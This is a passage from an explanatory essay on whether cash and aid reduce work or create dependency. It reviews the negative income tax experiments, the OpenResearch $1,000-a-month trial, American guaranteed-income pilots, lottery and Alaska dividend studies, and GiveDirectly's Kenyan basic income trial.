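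Sachs also named countries that had received aid and then outgrown it, including South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia. He picked them knowing how they turned out, so they show that aid need not create lasting reliance, but not how often it does. He added that Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, had praised Moyo's book while aid supplied nearly half of his government's revenue. Sachs took that share as a sign of how much good aid was doing, though Moyo could cite it as a measure of dependency.

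### The view that form decides

Sachs defended some kinds of aid but not others. He wanted America to ship less food and do more to help Africans grow their own. Others go further and argue that whether help strengthens or weakens people depends mainly on what is given and how.

The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo are the best-known advocates of this view. Their book *Poor Economics* (2011) argues that slogans such as "Foreign aid kills development" contain some truth but leave little room for actual poor people, and that nobody asks these people what they think or want. El-Geressi's *Foreign Aid* summarizes their argument that comparing whole countries can't settle the dispute, because some projects work and others fail badly. They would test each program separately, as Cohen and Dupas did with the pricing of bed nets in Kenya.

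Tests like this can also show which part of a program matters. Karlan and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana in which giving people goats, without the training and other support that usually go with them, had no lasting effect. Under the simplest version of the trap, the goats alone should have been enough.

Critics doubt that such testing deserves its prominence. 3ie's *The wrong fight* reports that Todd Moss, a development specialist, calls randomized trials a dead end that does not move politicians. Karlan answered that a donor still wants some information before spending money. In *More evidence won't save development, but it will help the poor*, he accepted that better evidence would not have prevented the recent dismantling of American aid. More basically, nobody can randomly assign a national road network or a port, so trials can test Sachs's claims about a cow much more easily than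 his claims about a continent.

One version of the view favors cash over goods. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a long-running income lets people wait for an opportunity that suits them. One person might pay for a move to the city, another for a child's place at a good school, and another for a machine she has just heard about, and a cow would suit none of them. Cash lets the recipient choose the goal instead of the donor, so it gives more room for agency and makes better use of what people know about their own lives. It also avoids the harm to Moyo's net maker, because his neighbors could spend the money on his nets.

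Cash has limits, though, since a family can't buy a road with it. A bed net also protects the neighbors by leaving fewer infected mosquitoes, but a family has little reason to pay for that benefit. Even a small charge put off most of the women in Cohen and Dupas's trial, so giving out the price of a net in cash would probably protect fewer people than giving out nets.

How cash is paid may also matter. Someone who gets a single large payment can buy a cow at once, whereas someone who gets the same total in monthly payments has to save up, which is hard when relatives nearby are hungry. Monthly payments offer better protection against a bad year, though.

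### Where the three positions part

The dispute turns on six questions of fact.

1. How much less do people in rich countries work when they receive cash? Murray's argument predicts a fall large enough to spoil a young man's work record. If form decides, payments with a high take-back rate should reduce work more than flat ones of the same size.

2. Does cash reduce work in poor countries? Sachs's trap predicts that recipients will work at least as much, and will move from casual labor to their own farms and businesses. Buchanan's recipient would take more time off.

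3. What remains after the payments stop? If help weakens people, former recipients should end up below the control group. A trap predicts a lasting gain for those whom the gift carried past the threshold, and none for the rest.

4. Do long stays on welfare change people, or their children? Senior and Murray thought that reliance became a habit which families passed on. If poverty does the damage, children whose parents got more help should need less of it as adults.

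5. Does foreign aid make governments tax less and listen less to their citizens? Moyo says it does. Sachs expects well-governed countries to outgrow aid, and those who stress form would expect money paid into a government's budget to have different effects from vaccines.

6. Does help weaken the will and ability to act alone? If Senior was right, recipients should give up sooner and aim lower. If insurance and relief from worry matter, they should feel more in control of their lives and attempt more.

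## Whether people in rich countries work less when given cash

Murray and most economists expect people to work less when they receive cash, because they can afford to. They disagree about how much less. Murray's Harold works so little in his twenties that he has no work record at thirty, while someone who responds only modestly to extra income might turn down a shift every other week. Governments and charities in North America have run experiments on this since 1968.

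### The negative income tax experiments

Negative income taxes had support from both the left and the right, including from the economists James Tobin and Milton Friedman. The US government tested them in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, and in Seattle and Denver. The governments of Canada and Manitoba ran a fifth experiment, Mincome, from 1974 to 1978. Researchers used a lottery to offer poor families one of several plans, usually for three to five years. The plans differed in how much income they guaranteed and how quickly payments shrank as earnings rose.

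For decades, reviewers agreed that the payments had reduced work only a little. In a widely cited survey, Gary Burtless (1987) estimated that the payments reduced hours worked in Seattle and Denver by 7 percent for husbands and 14 percent for wives. At the other sites, researchers could not distinguish most of the changes from zero. The published reductions for Manitoba's Mincome experiment were only 1 percent for men and 3 percent for wives. Based on such numbers, an article that Riddell and Riddell quote called Mincome "a staggering success."

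Riddell and Riddell re-analyzed the data on two-parent families and concluded that the consensus was wrong. They circulated their re-analysis in October 2025, and it has since appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics*, according to Dolan's *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (2026).

### What the first analysts left out

The New Jersey experiment enrolled 1,357 families. The original analysts kept only 693, the couples who stayed married throughout and missed few interviews. They also excluded the first and last six months of the three-year experiment, because families might still be adjusting to the payments or preparing for them to end. Riddell and Riddell reanalyzed the data with the excluded families and months included.

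Manitoba's experiment, Mincome, had lost far more data. It had a fixed budget during years of high inflation, and by the time payments ended, new governments had other priorities. Nobody wrote a final report, and most of the records stayed on paper. The only published study of couples' work used data that nobody has been able to reproduce, and it mixed husbands with childless single men. Riddell and Riddell collected the missing records by hand from the Archives of Canada in Winnipeg. They added couples who had separated and about 260 families who had joined late, increasing the sample by 65 percent to 821 couples.

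They set Seattle and Gary aside because the lottery appears to have failed there. Boeing, Seattle's dominant employer, nearly collapsed as the experiment began. All the control families entered in December 1970, but half of the families on the payment entered between August and October 1971, around the time local unemployment peaked at 14 percent. Before they received any money, these families were already earning roughly 50 percent less than the control group. In Gary, mass layoffs at the steel mills began in June 1971, and the payment and control groups enrolled at different rates before and after that date.

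The remaining sites passed these checks. The estimates below compare all couples who were offered the payment with control couples.

| Change caused by the offer | Denver | Manitoba | New Jersey and Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wives' hours a year | −101 (21%) | −144 (26%) | −86 (36%) |
| Share of wives with a job | −6.2 points | −7.0 points | −4.8 points |
| Husbands' hours a year | −173 (10%) | −123 (8%) | −35 (2%), within chance |
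| Share of husbands with a job | −4.6 points | −4.6 points | −0.7 points, within chance |

The percentage drops for wives look large partly because so few wives had jobs. In New Jersey and Pennsylvania, only about 15 percent of control wives were working at any one time. Control wives, including those without jobs, averaged less than five hours of work a week, so a 36 percent drop was less than two hours a week. Combined figures for husbands and wives give a better sense of scale. Couples in Denver worked about 274 fewer hours a year than control couples, a 12 percent drop, and couples in Manitoba worked about 13 percent less.

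These averages include families who turned the offer down or earned too much to receive anything, so the effect on families who received money must have been larger. But families had a reason to hide earnings, because every dollar they reported reduced their payment. Vivalt and colleagues list misreported income among the main flaws of the American experiments. The re-analysis still relies on what families said about their work, so some of the missing hours may have been worked but not reported.

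The estimates also combine the income effect with the effect of taking back part of the payment as earnings rise, and they date from a time when married women moved in and out of paid work more readily than they do now. For both reasons, a flat payment of the same size would probably reduce work less today. But Riddell and Riddell caution that married women who work few hours still respond strongly to changes in pay, and that their families are among the most likely to qualify for help.

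### Marriage and happiness

The experiments' finding about divorce hurt the negative income tax in Congress more than anything they found about work. The official report on the Seattle and Denver experiments claimed that the payments had "dramatically increased" the rate at which white and black couples broke up. Gilbert Steiner, who reviewed the congressional testimony, concluded that this claim had persuaded key politicians that a guaranteed income would break up families.

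Riddell and Riddell found that the whole effect came from Seattle, where the lottery had failed. Separations there were 6.8 percentage points more common among families offered the payment than in the control group, where the rate was 21 percent. In Denver the difference was 1.5 points, which chance could explain, and in Manitoba separations were slightly less common among those offered the payment. The Denver estimate has a margin of error of about five points, so a small increase is still possible, but there is no longer good evidence of a large one.

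Manitoba's records also contained a survey of husbands and wives that nobody had analyzed. About two years into the experiment, the payment had raised the share of wives who were happy with their marriage by 12 percentage points, from 75 percent in the control group. The share of wives satisfied with their husband's help around the house rose by 15 points, from 57 percent. Husbands' satisfaction with their marriage rose by about 7 points, though the evidence for this is weaker. The share who said they were happy with life in general rose by about 5 points for both sexes.

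The couples were working less and appeared to be getting along better, which doesn't look like demoralization. But only about 500 wives and about as many husbands answered the questions about marriage, and none of the questions measured time spent on housework. More recent evidence is less encouraging. In the OpenResearch trial of $1,000 a month, Vivalt and colleagues found no significant change in marriage or divorce, and *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found only limited changes in how households divided their work.

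### Single mothers who were already on welfare

The old consensus was too pessimistic about single mothers. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2024) found that single mothers who had been on welfare worked more under the payment, after analyzing them separately from mothers who had been working.

In their 2021 working paper, Riddell and Riddell estimate the increase in hours worked in Denver at about 35 percent. Mothers who had been working cut their hours by about 10 percent. The two changes roughly cancel out in the overall average, so earlier researchers who looked only at the average missed them. In Manitoba, the payment raised single mothers' employment by 14 percentage points and their hours by 210 a year, about a third more than before.

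The take-back rate explains why more generous help could lead to more work. Beyond a small allowance, Manitoba's welfare program cut a mother's benefit by a dollar for every dollar she earned, while the negative income tax let her keep part of her pay. Its guarantee was also higher than her welfare benefit, which gave her a reason to work less, but being able to keep more of her earnings had a stronger effect.

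This supports Murray's complaint that the old welfare rules discouraged work, but it also shows that a government can fix the problem without giving less. Unlike the Denver estimate, the Manitoba estimate calls for some caution because it comes from the public data file that Riddell and Riddell later found to be incomplete.

### A flat payment of $1,000 a month

The OpenResearch trial, which compared $1,000 a month with $50 a month, is the best test of the income effect alone. The payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago. Before the trial, their household incomes were at most three times the poverty line and averaged $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

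Vivalt and colleagues found that the payment reduced the share of people working by 3.9 percentage points. That estimate combines surveys, which showed a fall of 2.2 points, with employers' reports to the state, which showed a fall of 6.6 points. Employers' reports leave out most gig work and self-employment, but the surveys showed no sign that recipients had switched to those.

Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week, a fall of about 5 percent, and their partners cut back by about as much. Most of the fall came from people not having a job at all, rather than from people working a shorter week. This may be because low-wage employers often give workers little choice over their hours, so someone who would like to work 35 hours a week may have to choose between 40 and none. Before the payments began, 44 percent of those with jobs said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

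Some recipients may have taken longer to find their next job. Spells without work averaged 7.8 months in the control group, and the payment lengthened them by about 0.8 months. Recipients were more likely to look for and apply for jobs, but they sent fewer applications. If they were holding out for better jobs, they did not get them, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour.

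The time diaries showed that the freed hours went mainly to leisure. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly rise. They were also more likely to report a health problem or disability that limited their work, perhaps because they could afford to see a doctor and get a diagnosis. That difference had faded by the final survey.

The result is far from what Murray's story would predict for a typical recipient. Most people kept working, and the average gap between jobs grew by less than a month. But there could still be a few people like Harold within that average. The fall in work also grew over the three years, though it appeared to narrow near the end. Critics can reasonably take that growth as a sign that a longer program would reduce work more.

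Couples in the trial cut their hours by about 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in Denver in the 1970s. If the form of help matters, one would expect a smaller cut in the trial, because only the Denver payments shrank as recipients earned more. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, since the payments also differed in size and women's work changed a lot between the two studies.

### What the household still gains

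One group received $950 a month more than the other, or $11,400 a year. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the extra money reduced household income from all other sources by about $3,300 a year, or 29 cents per extra dollar. The recipient's own income accounted for about 16 of those cents, and the income of partners and other household members for the rest.

So the household kept 71 cents of each dollar and had about $8,100 a year more than a control household. The $3,300 fall in income is an adjusted figure, because the researchers thought people's direct answers about household income overstated the fall. Without the adjustment, the fall was about $4,200, and the household still had $7,200 more.

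For each dollar of cash, recipients and their partners gave up 29 cents of earnings, but together they had about 2.4 more hours a week away from paid work, or roughly 125 hours a year. They chose to take that time, so they presumably valued it more than the money they could have earned. If the only goal is to raise a family's income, the 29 cents can be treated as a cost, and a donor would have to give about $1,400 to leave the family $1,000 richer. There is less reason to count it as a loss if the goal is to improve the family's life.

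A helper who refused the money to keep this family working would leave it $8,100 a year poorer in exchange for those 2.4 hours of work a week. To justify the refusal for the family's own sake, the helper would need evidence that the lost hours do serious harm later.

### Why summaries of the American pilots disagree

Since 2017, American cities and charities have run at least 122 guaranteed-income pilots, paying about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Corinth and Mayhew found that 30 of these pilots assigned payments by lottery and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four pilots with more than 500 recipients, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), Economic Security Project's review of more than 40 pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment.

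Part of the disagreement comes from small samples. Five of the 30 pilots each had 110 recipients and 132 people in the control group. If half of each group would have had a job without the cash, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 13 points in either direction. A true fall of 3 points could show up as anything from a fall of 16 points to a gain of 10. The five pilots reported changes of −10, −8, 0, +1 and +2 points, about what one would expect from that much noise.

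The average of 0.8 points gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as the Los Angeles pilot, which had 3,202. Weighting each pilot by its number of recipients instead gives an average of about −0.4 points from Corinth and Mayhew's figures. Their figure for the large pilots is also sensitive to the size cutoff they chose.

| Pilot | Recipients | Change in share with a job |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 points |
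| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5 points |
| Denver | 402 | +20 points |
| Baby's First Years | 400 | −1 point |
| Newark, New Jersey | 400 | 0 points |

The top four rows average −3.2 points. Lowering the cutoff from 500 recipients to 400 would make the average of all seven +0.9, entirely because of Denver. The pilot there served homeless people, who may need money for a phone or a room before they can look for work, so a large gain could be real. Pilots in Rochester, New York, and Oakland, with 351 and 300 recipients, also reported gains of 10 points or more. Small samples explain a lot of the spread, but these three results are too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

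Attrition may explain some of the reported gains in employment. In the 26 pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it, an average of 37 percent of participants were missing from the results. Suppose a pilot has 100 recipients, 50 of whom have jobs at the end, and 20 of those without jobs stop answering surveys. Of the 80 who remain, 62.5 percent have jobs. If half the control group also has jobs, but its employed and jobless members drop out at the same rate, the payment will seem to have raised employment by 12.5 percentage points when it had no effect. Attrition can also produce a false fall, and may have done so in Los Angeles, where more than half the sample was missing.

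Economic Security Project reaches a more positive conclusion partly because it uses weaker comparisons. It reports that employment rose from 37 to 66 percent during a Seattle pilot, but gives no figure for similar people who got no money. People often enroll in programs for the poor at a low point, and some would have found work anyway. In the OpenResearch trial, incomes rose among people who got $1,000 a month, but they rose more among people who got $50. Without the second group, the trial would have looked like a success.

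The results also depend on which outcome is measured. The Economic Security Project reports that the share of recipients working full-time in Ithaca, New York, rose by 10 percentage points over the year. Corinth and Mayhew include part-time work and compare recipients with the control group, and they estimate an effect of zero. The two figures can both be right if people moved from part-time to full-time jobs.

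In its review, Economic Security Project says that people who work less after receiving cash often drop a second or third job to spend more time with their children. It cites single parents in the OpenResearch trial, who were 18 percent less likely to work two jobs. Across all recipients in that trial, though, Vivalt and colleagues found that the fall in work came mainly from people leaving their main job, and that time spent on childcare hardly changed.

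None of these authors is neutral. The Economic Security Project campaigns for guaranteed income and funded early pilots in Jackson, Mississippi, and Stockton, California. Its review ends by calling for cash in place of work requirements. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank where Murray spent much of his career. Corinth had earlier co-written a prediction that a more generous child tax credit would lead about 1.5 million parents to stop working. The institute takes no official position, and the paper includes the figures for every pilot, so readers can check what happens when the cutoff moves.

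OpenResearch also had a stake in the result. One of its funders, OpenAI head Sam Altman, had argued that advancing technology might make a basic income necessary. The study's finding that people worked less is somewhat more believable because a supporter of basic income would not have hoped for it. For that reason, and because the study was large, lost few participants and used employers' records, it is the best guide to the effect of a large payment on how much low-income Americans work. The other pilots leave open the possibility that cash raises employment among people with unusual barriers to work, but they don't support the claim that it does so generally.

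All of the pilots ran at least partly during the pandemic or the high inflation that followed. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear relation between a pilot's dates and its result, but they warn that people might respond differently in ordinary times.

### Finland and Germany

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as the basic unemployment benefit. They no longer had to look for a job to receive the money, and they could keep it if they found one. The payment therefore made them no richer while they were unemployed, but it increased how much they gained by taking a job.

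Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that the number of days people worked did not clearly change in the first year of Finland's basic income experiment, even though the share of full-time earnings lost to taxes and reduced benefits fell by 23 percentage points. The stronger incentive did not produce clear gains like those among single mothers in Denver and Manitoba, but many of the Finns had been unemployed for a long time and may have had few job offers. Dropping the duty to look for work did not reduce employment either, which counts against the fear that unconditional help makes people idle.

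In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so the payment may not explain the whole difference.

In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid just over 100 people €1,200 a month for three years, starting in 2021. They were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had low to middle incomes. The German Institute for Economic Research reported in 2025 that they kept working about 40 hours a week, like the control group. With so few recipients, the researchers could easily have missed a fall of one or two hours like the one in the American trial. Still, the result counts against the idea that many young people would quit if someone covered their basic expenses for three years.

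### Money that lasts

People who know that a payment will stop in three years have a good reason to keep their jobs, but a large lottery prize can support its winner for decades. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, whose 2024 study Corinth and Mayhew summarize, found that American winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, nearly twice the response in the OpenResearch trial.

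The two figures are not directly comparable. A lottery prize usually arrives as a lump sum, so researchers have to assume how quickly winners will spend it to estimate the yearly income it provides. Vivalt and colleagues also point out that lottery players may have higher incomes and be more willing to take risks than people who would receive a guaranteed income. Smaller studies of American winners and a large study in Sweden found weaker responses.

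The Swedish study, by David Cesarini and colleagues (2017), bears most directly on dependency because it followed lottery winners for years. Their earnings fell soon after they won and stayed lower, but they did not keep falling, as we would expect if living on unearned money gradually destroyed the habit of working. The winners seem to have used some of their money to take more time off, then kept working at that reduced level.

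Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a permanent yearly dividend from its oil wealth, which came to $1,606 in 2019. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment. This may be because residents' spending creates enough local jobs to offset any fall in willingness to work.

Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn (2018) found in survey data on individuals that the dividend did reduce work. By their largest estimates, a 10 percent rise in income reduces work by 1.4 to 1.8 percent, close to what Corinth and Mayhew calculate for employment in the OpenResearch trial. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shares casino profits among its members, and Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) found no effect of these payments on parents' employment.

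Corinth and Mayhew warn that a permanent payment to everyone might change social norms about work, which no temporary pilot could detect. Murray similarly argued that men stop respecting work once enough of their neighbors give it up. Alaska has paid dividends for more than forty years and shows no sign of this. But nobody can live on $1,606 a year, so Alaska's experience doesn't show whether people would still respect work if nobody needed a job.

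## Whether people in poor countries work less when given cash

Most people in the American trials either had an employer or were looking for one. In the Kenyan counties of Bomet and Siaya, where the charity GiveDirectly is running a 12-year trial of a basic income, 73 percent of households had a farm at the start and 21 percent had some other business. Cash there can pay for time off, but it can also buy seed, livestock or goods for a shop.

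*Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) reviewed seven trials of cash programs in developing countries. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) describes the effects on work in that review as mostly positive and at worst zero. But six of the seven programs required recipients to meet conditions, such as keeping their children in school, so the review contained little evidence on unconditional help.

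### Combining 72 programs

Crosta and colleagues collected 115 studies of 72 programs in 34 low- and middle-income countries. They included a program only if researchers had assigned the cash at random, the control group got little or nothing, and recipients did not have to do anything to keep receiving it. They left out programs that combined cash with substantial training or coaching.

To combine the results, they assumed that each program has its own true effect and that these effects vary around a common average. Each trial's result is its program's true effect plus some chance error. The model estimates the average, how much the true effects differ between programs, and the likely effect of each program. It pulls each trial's result toward the average, and pulls imprecise results more strongly.

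Suppose the average program raises employment by 3 percentage points, and the true effects of individual programs typically differ from that average by 3 points. Two trials each report a gain of 12 points. In the smaller trial, chance typically moves the result by 6 points, so the model gives that result a weight of 3²/(3² + 6²), or 0.2, and estimates the program's effect at 3 + 0.2 × (12 − 3), or 4.8 points. In the larger trial, chance typically moves the result by only 1 point, so the weight is 0.9 and the estimate is 11.1 points.

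Crosta and colleagues divided each effect by the amount of money paid before combining the trials, so that programs would not look better just because they paid more. They did this in two ways, using the total paid so far and the average per month. The table gives their estimates for a program of median size, in 2010 dollars adjusted for local prices. Under their model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true average lies in the range in parentheses.

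| Average effect | For $409 in total | For $29 a month | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people doing any work for income | +3.4 points (1.7 to 5.2) | +4.6 points (1.8 to 7.5) | 17 estimates, 11 programs |
| Hours worked a week | +0.3 (−0.3 to 0.9) | +0.02 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 25 estimates, 13 programs |
| Monthly income | +$5.90 ($4.10 to $7.80) | +$6.70 ($4.50 to $9.00) | 88 estimates, 38 programs |

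Crosta and colleagues use income to test "dependency" theories. If cash made people passive, recipients would earn less, but the whole estimated range for the effect on income is above zero. In a later version of the paper, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2026) find no evidence that cash demotivates income-generating activity "on average".

Surveys might wrongly count the payments themselves as income, but that error can't easily explain the gains from lump sums. After the money had stopped arriving, people who had received a lump sum were earning about $1.20 more a month, or $14.40 a year, for each $100 they had been given.

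Income alone doesn't measure how much people work, since a woman with a new cow may earn more without working longer. The estimates for work are less clear than those for income. More people did some work, but average hours hardly changed. Both can happen if, for example, a woman starts selling tomatoes two mornings a week and her husband cuts back by the same number of hours.

### How firm the averages are

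Only 17 estimates support the rise in the share of people working, and two of them come from one unusually successful program in Nigeria. The program paid about $20 a month and raised the share of wives doing paid work by 6 percentage points after two years and 10.7 points after four.

There is even less evidence on whether people work less while they are still receiving cash. Of the programs with data on who was working, only five were still paying when researchers surveyed recipients. Their results imply that a typical payment of $23 a month raises the share of people working by about 2 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 6. Income is better evidence on this question. In seven programs that were still paying, income rose by $26 for each $100 of monthly payment, with a range of $12 to $41.

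When a study didn't report total income, Crosta and colleagues used whichever type of income was largest in the control group, such as wages or business profits. This can distort the income estimates. If someone gives up a wage job to open a shop, for example, counting only her profits exaggerates her gain. Crosta and colleagues checked for this by using only studies that reported total income, and the estimated gain was slightly larger.

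Recipients do seem to move from wage work to self-employment. The estimates imply that a payment of $29 a month lowers the share of people in wage work by about 3 percentage points and raises the share working for themselves by about 4. Most of the new self-employment is outside farming. The rise is about 12 points in programs that pay women and under 1 point in programs that don't target either sex.

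Results also vary a lot from place to place, and the model explains little of the variation in who works. The average result is therefore a poor guide to what the next program will do. It is more useful as evidence against the general claim that cash makes poor people idle.

### The Kenyan trial

Researchers randomly assigned the 295 villages in GiveDirectly's trial to four groups. In 44 villages, every adult gets about $22.50 a month for 12 years. In 80 villages, every adult got the same monthly payment for two years. In 71 villages, every adult got about $500 at the start, in two installments. The other 100 villages got nothing. About 23,000 adults were eligible for payments, which began in 2018.

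The monthly payment was enough to cover basic food needs. GiveDirectly's *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study* (2023) puts the extreme poverty line in Kenya at about $33 a month, and about half of the villagers lived below it.

Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, shortly before the two-year payments ended. By then, adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. The people promised 12 years of payments differed from those promised two mainly in what they expected to receive later, so the trial is unusually informative about the effects of expecting future payments.

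The table compares each group with the control villages. "Within chance" marks changes that chance alone would produce more than one time in ten.

| | 12 years of payments | 2 years of payments | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of farms and businesses | +14% | +5%, within chance | +20% |
| Their revenue minus costs | +52% | +27% | +65% |
| Household income, not counting the cash | +20%, within chance | +27% | +51% |
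| Total hours of work per household | +2%, within chance | +4%, within chance | +3%, within chance |
| Hours of wage work | −10% | −7%, within chance | −3%, within chance |
| Hours in non-farm businesses | +18% | +17% | +16%, within chance |

Households promised 12 years of payments worked 62 hours a year more than control households, which averaged 2,752 hours. The margin of error was about 133 hours, so a fall of more than about 3 percent is unlikely. By comparison, low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month cut their hours by about 5 percent.

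Wage work fell by about 100 hours a year per household, all of it in farm labor for other people. Hours in the household's own non-farm business rose by about as much. Wages for hired labor rose, and the researchers infer that workers from outside the villages filled the gap. A landowner who saw only his own fields might have concluded that cash had made the locals lazy. Senior relied heavily on such employers for his evidence in 1834, and few of them would have known what a laborer did after he stopped working for them.

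Most of the business growth came from small shops. The revenue figures don't subtract the cost of a family's own labor, so they overstate profit in the usual sense. Some of the growth may have come from sales that shops elsewhere lost, since households began spending more in their own village. The researchers found no clear sign of harm to neighboring villages, but the trial was not well suited to detecting it.

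Higher prices probably don't explain the growth. This trial's price data are too imprecise to settle the question, but Dennis Egger and colleagues studied large one-time payments in the same region and found that prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. Recipients in that study did not work less either.

Two of the five researchers, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and serve as unpaid directors, so they had an interest in a good result. The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance, and 97 percent of households answered the survey, which gives some protection against bias. But hours and earnings are self-reported, and few Kenyan villagers have payroll records to check them against.

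People did move into work of their own choosing, but Banerjee and colleagues found no improvement in how far those promised 12 years of payments felt in control of their lives. They scored 0.2 points below the control group's average of 16.75, though the evidence for a drop is weak. GiveDirectly therefore goes further than the paper when it says in its summary that the payments improved agency.

### Why the long promise did not reduce work

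People who expected ten more years of payments and people whose payments were about to stop worked nearly the same hours. The difference was less than 2 percent, small enough to be due to chance. The income effect should have led the first group to take more time off right away, because they could expect to be much richer over their lifetimes.

One likely reason is that the promise made self-employment more rewarding. A woman thinking of opening a shop knew that her customers would have cash for another decade, that she would have money coming in to expand the shop, and that she could still buy food if it failed. People who stayed in hired work also earned higher wages. These changes create a substitution effect toward more work, which can offset the income effect.

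People promised 12 years of payments also saved more for large purchases. Many Kenyans belong to savings clubs whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. The 12-year group paid in about 70 percent more than the control group, while those on two-year payments paid in only slightly more.

The payment also covered little beyond food, so someone who wanted to improve her roof or send her son to secondary school still had to earn the money.

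The trial can't show how much each of these reasons mattered. Banerjee and colleagues built a mathematical model of their results, but the households in it choose only how much to save and invest, not how many hours to work. The model can help explain why people started businesses, but not why their total hours stayed the same.

### Why the lump sum did more for business than two years of payments

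In the model, a family can't borrow, its savings slowly lose value, and a business earns a high return only after the family pays a fixed cost to open it. In one simulation, a shop costs $2,900 to open, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The family has $1,432 in savings and earns $210 a month.

If the family gets a lump sum of about $3,000, it can open the shop immediately. If it gets $131 a month for many years, it saves up and opens the shop later, because it will still have plenty of time to profit from it. If the monthly payments last only a short time, they are nearly over by the time the family could afford the shop. The family's income will then fall back to $210 a month, leaving little to invest in more stock, so it never opens the shop and spends the money on other things.

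When the shop cost $1,450 instead of $2,900, all three families in the model opened it at once. All three also opened the $2,900 shop when the payments were twice as large. So in the model, short-term payments fail to create a business only when the business costs a lot compared with the payments.

This fits how people on two-year payments spent the money. They bought more household goods than people promised 12 years of payments, and theirs was the only group in which children's height and weight clearly improved. They also worked as many hours as anyone else, so their smaller business gains aren't evidence of idleness.

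OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that the lump-sum group did best, even compared with people promised 12 years of payments. The raw figures for businesses and their earnings support this, but chance could easily explain the gap between those two groups. There is much stronger evidence that lump sums created more businesses than two-year payments did. Lump sums reduced symptoms of depression only about half as much as the 12-year promise did. The researchers suggest that people who had already spent their money may have worried about having nothing to fall back on.

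When the researchers phoned households during the pandemic in 2020, recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses, although the cash still modestly reduced hunger, sickness and depression. GiveDirectly says the researchers aim to survey people again after 7 and 12 years, which should show whether people keep working as much after receiving payments for most of a decade. By the end, the 12-year group will have received about six times as much money as the other recipients.

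### Pensions in South Africa

The best-known evidence that cash reduces work comes from South Africa's old-age pension. In the 1990s it paid about twice the average income of black South Africans, and many pensioners shared it with grown children and grandchildren. In *Public Policy and Extended Families* (2003), Marianne Bertrand, Sendhil Mullainathan and Douglas Miller found that working-age relatives worked much less in households where an older member had reached pension age. Oldest sons cut their hours most. The relatives' own earnings did not affect the pension, so the drop in work looks like a large income effect.

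But the study used a single survey that counted only people living in the household at the time. If a grandmother's pension pays for her daughter's bus fare to Durban, and the daughter finds a job there, the survey misses the daughter's work. If an unemployed nephew moves in because there is now food in the house, the survey counts him as a household member without work. Both moves would make the pension seem to reduce work.

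In *Labor Supply Responses to Large Social Transfers* (2009), Cally Ardington, Anne Case and Victoria Hosegood followed the same families over time, including members who had left to work elsewhere. They found that employment rose slightly when someone in the household began receiving a pension. The money helped people leave to look for work, and a grandmother could look after their children while they were away. The data came from one rural district in KwaZulu-Natal, so they don't rule out a fall in work elsewhere, but they show that the earlier result could come from who was living in the house at the time of the survey.

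### Why rich and poor countries may differ

One explanation is that poor people in poor countries have more good investments they can't otherwise afford. The average control household in Kenya had debts worth less than a month's spending, and only 13 percent of households had a bank account at the start. A few hundred dollars could stock a shop there. Vivalt and colleagues found no clear rise in new businesses among Americans who received $1,000 a month. Opening a business in Dallas may require a lease, a license and insurance, and an American with a good plan has a better chance of getting a loan.

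This explanation doesn't require a poverty trap. Crosta and colleagues found that larger payments brought roughly the same benefit per dollar as smaller ones, so people seem able to put even modest sums to use.

People in poor countries also have fewer ways to get by without working. A warehouse worker in Chicago who leaves her job can live for a while on $1,000 a month, perhaps with help from food stamps and a partner's wage. Someone in rural Kenya who stopped working would have enough for food and little else. A Kenyan farmer can also take an afternoon off without giving up her farm, while many Americans can't choose to work a slightly shorter week.

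The size of the payment explains some of the difference. The typical program in the meta-analysis paid about a dollar a day, too little for anyone to stop working. But size explains the Kenyan result less well. The cash there equaled about 11 percent of spending in control villages and about 60 percent of the income households reported earning. Surveys in poor villages often record far more spending than income. Relative to reported income, the Kenyan payment was larger than the American one, which raised household income by about 40 percent.

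Some of the difference may also come from what researchers count as work. In the American trial, employers' records showed a fall in employment three times as large as surveys did. In Kenya there are only surveys, and most of the work is self-employment. A woman who swaps eight hours of weeding someone else's maize for eight hours at her own stall reports no change in hours, even if she spends half that time chatting while she waits for customers. Her life has become easier, and her income may have gone up, but the survey can't show whether she is putting in as much effort.

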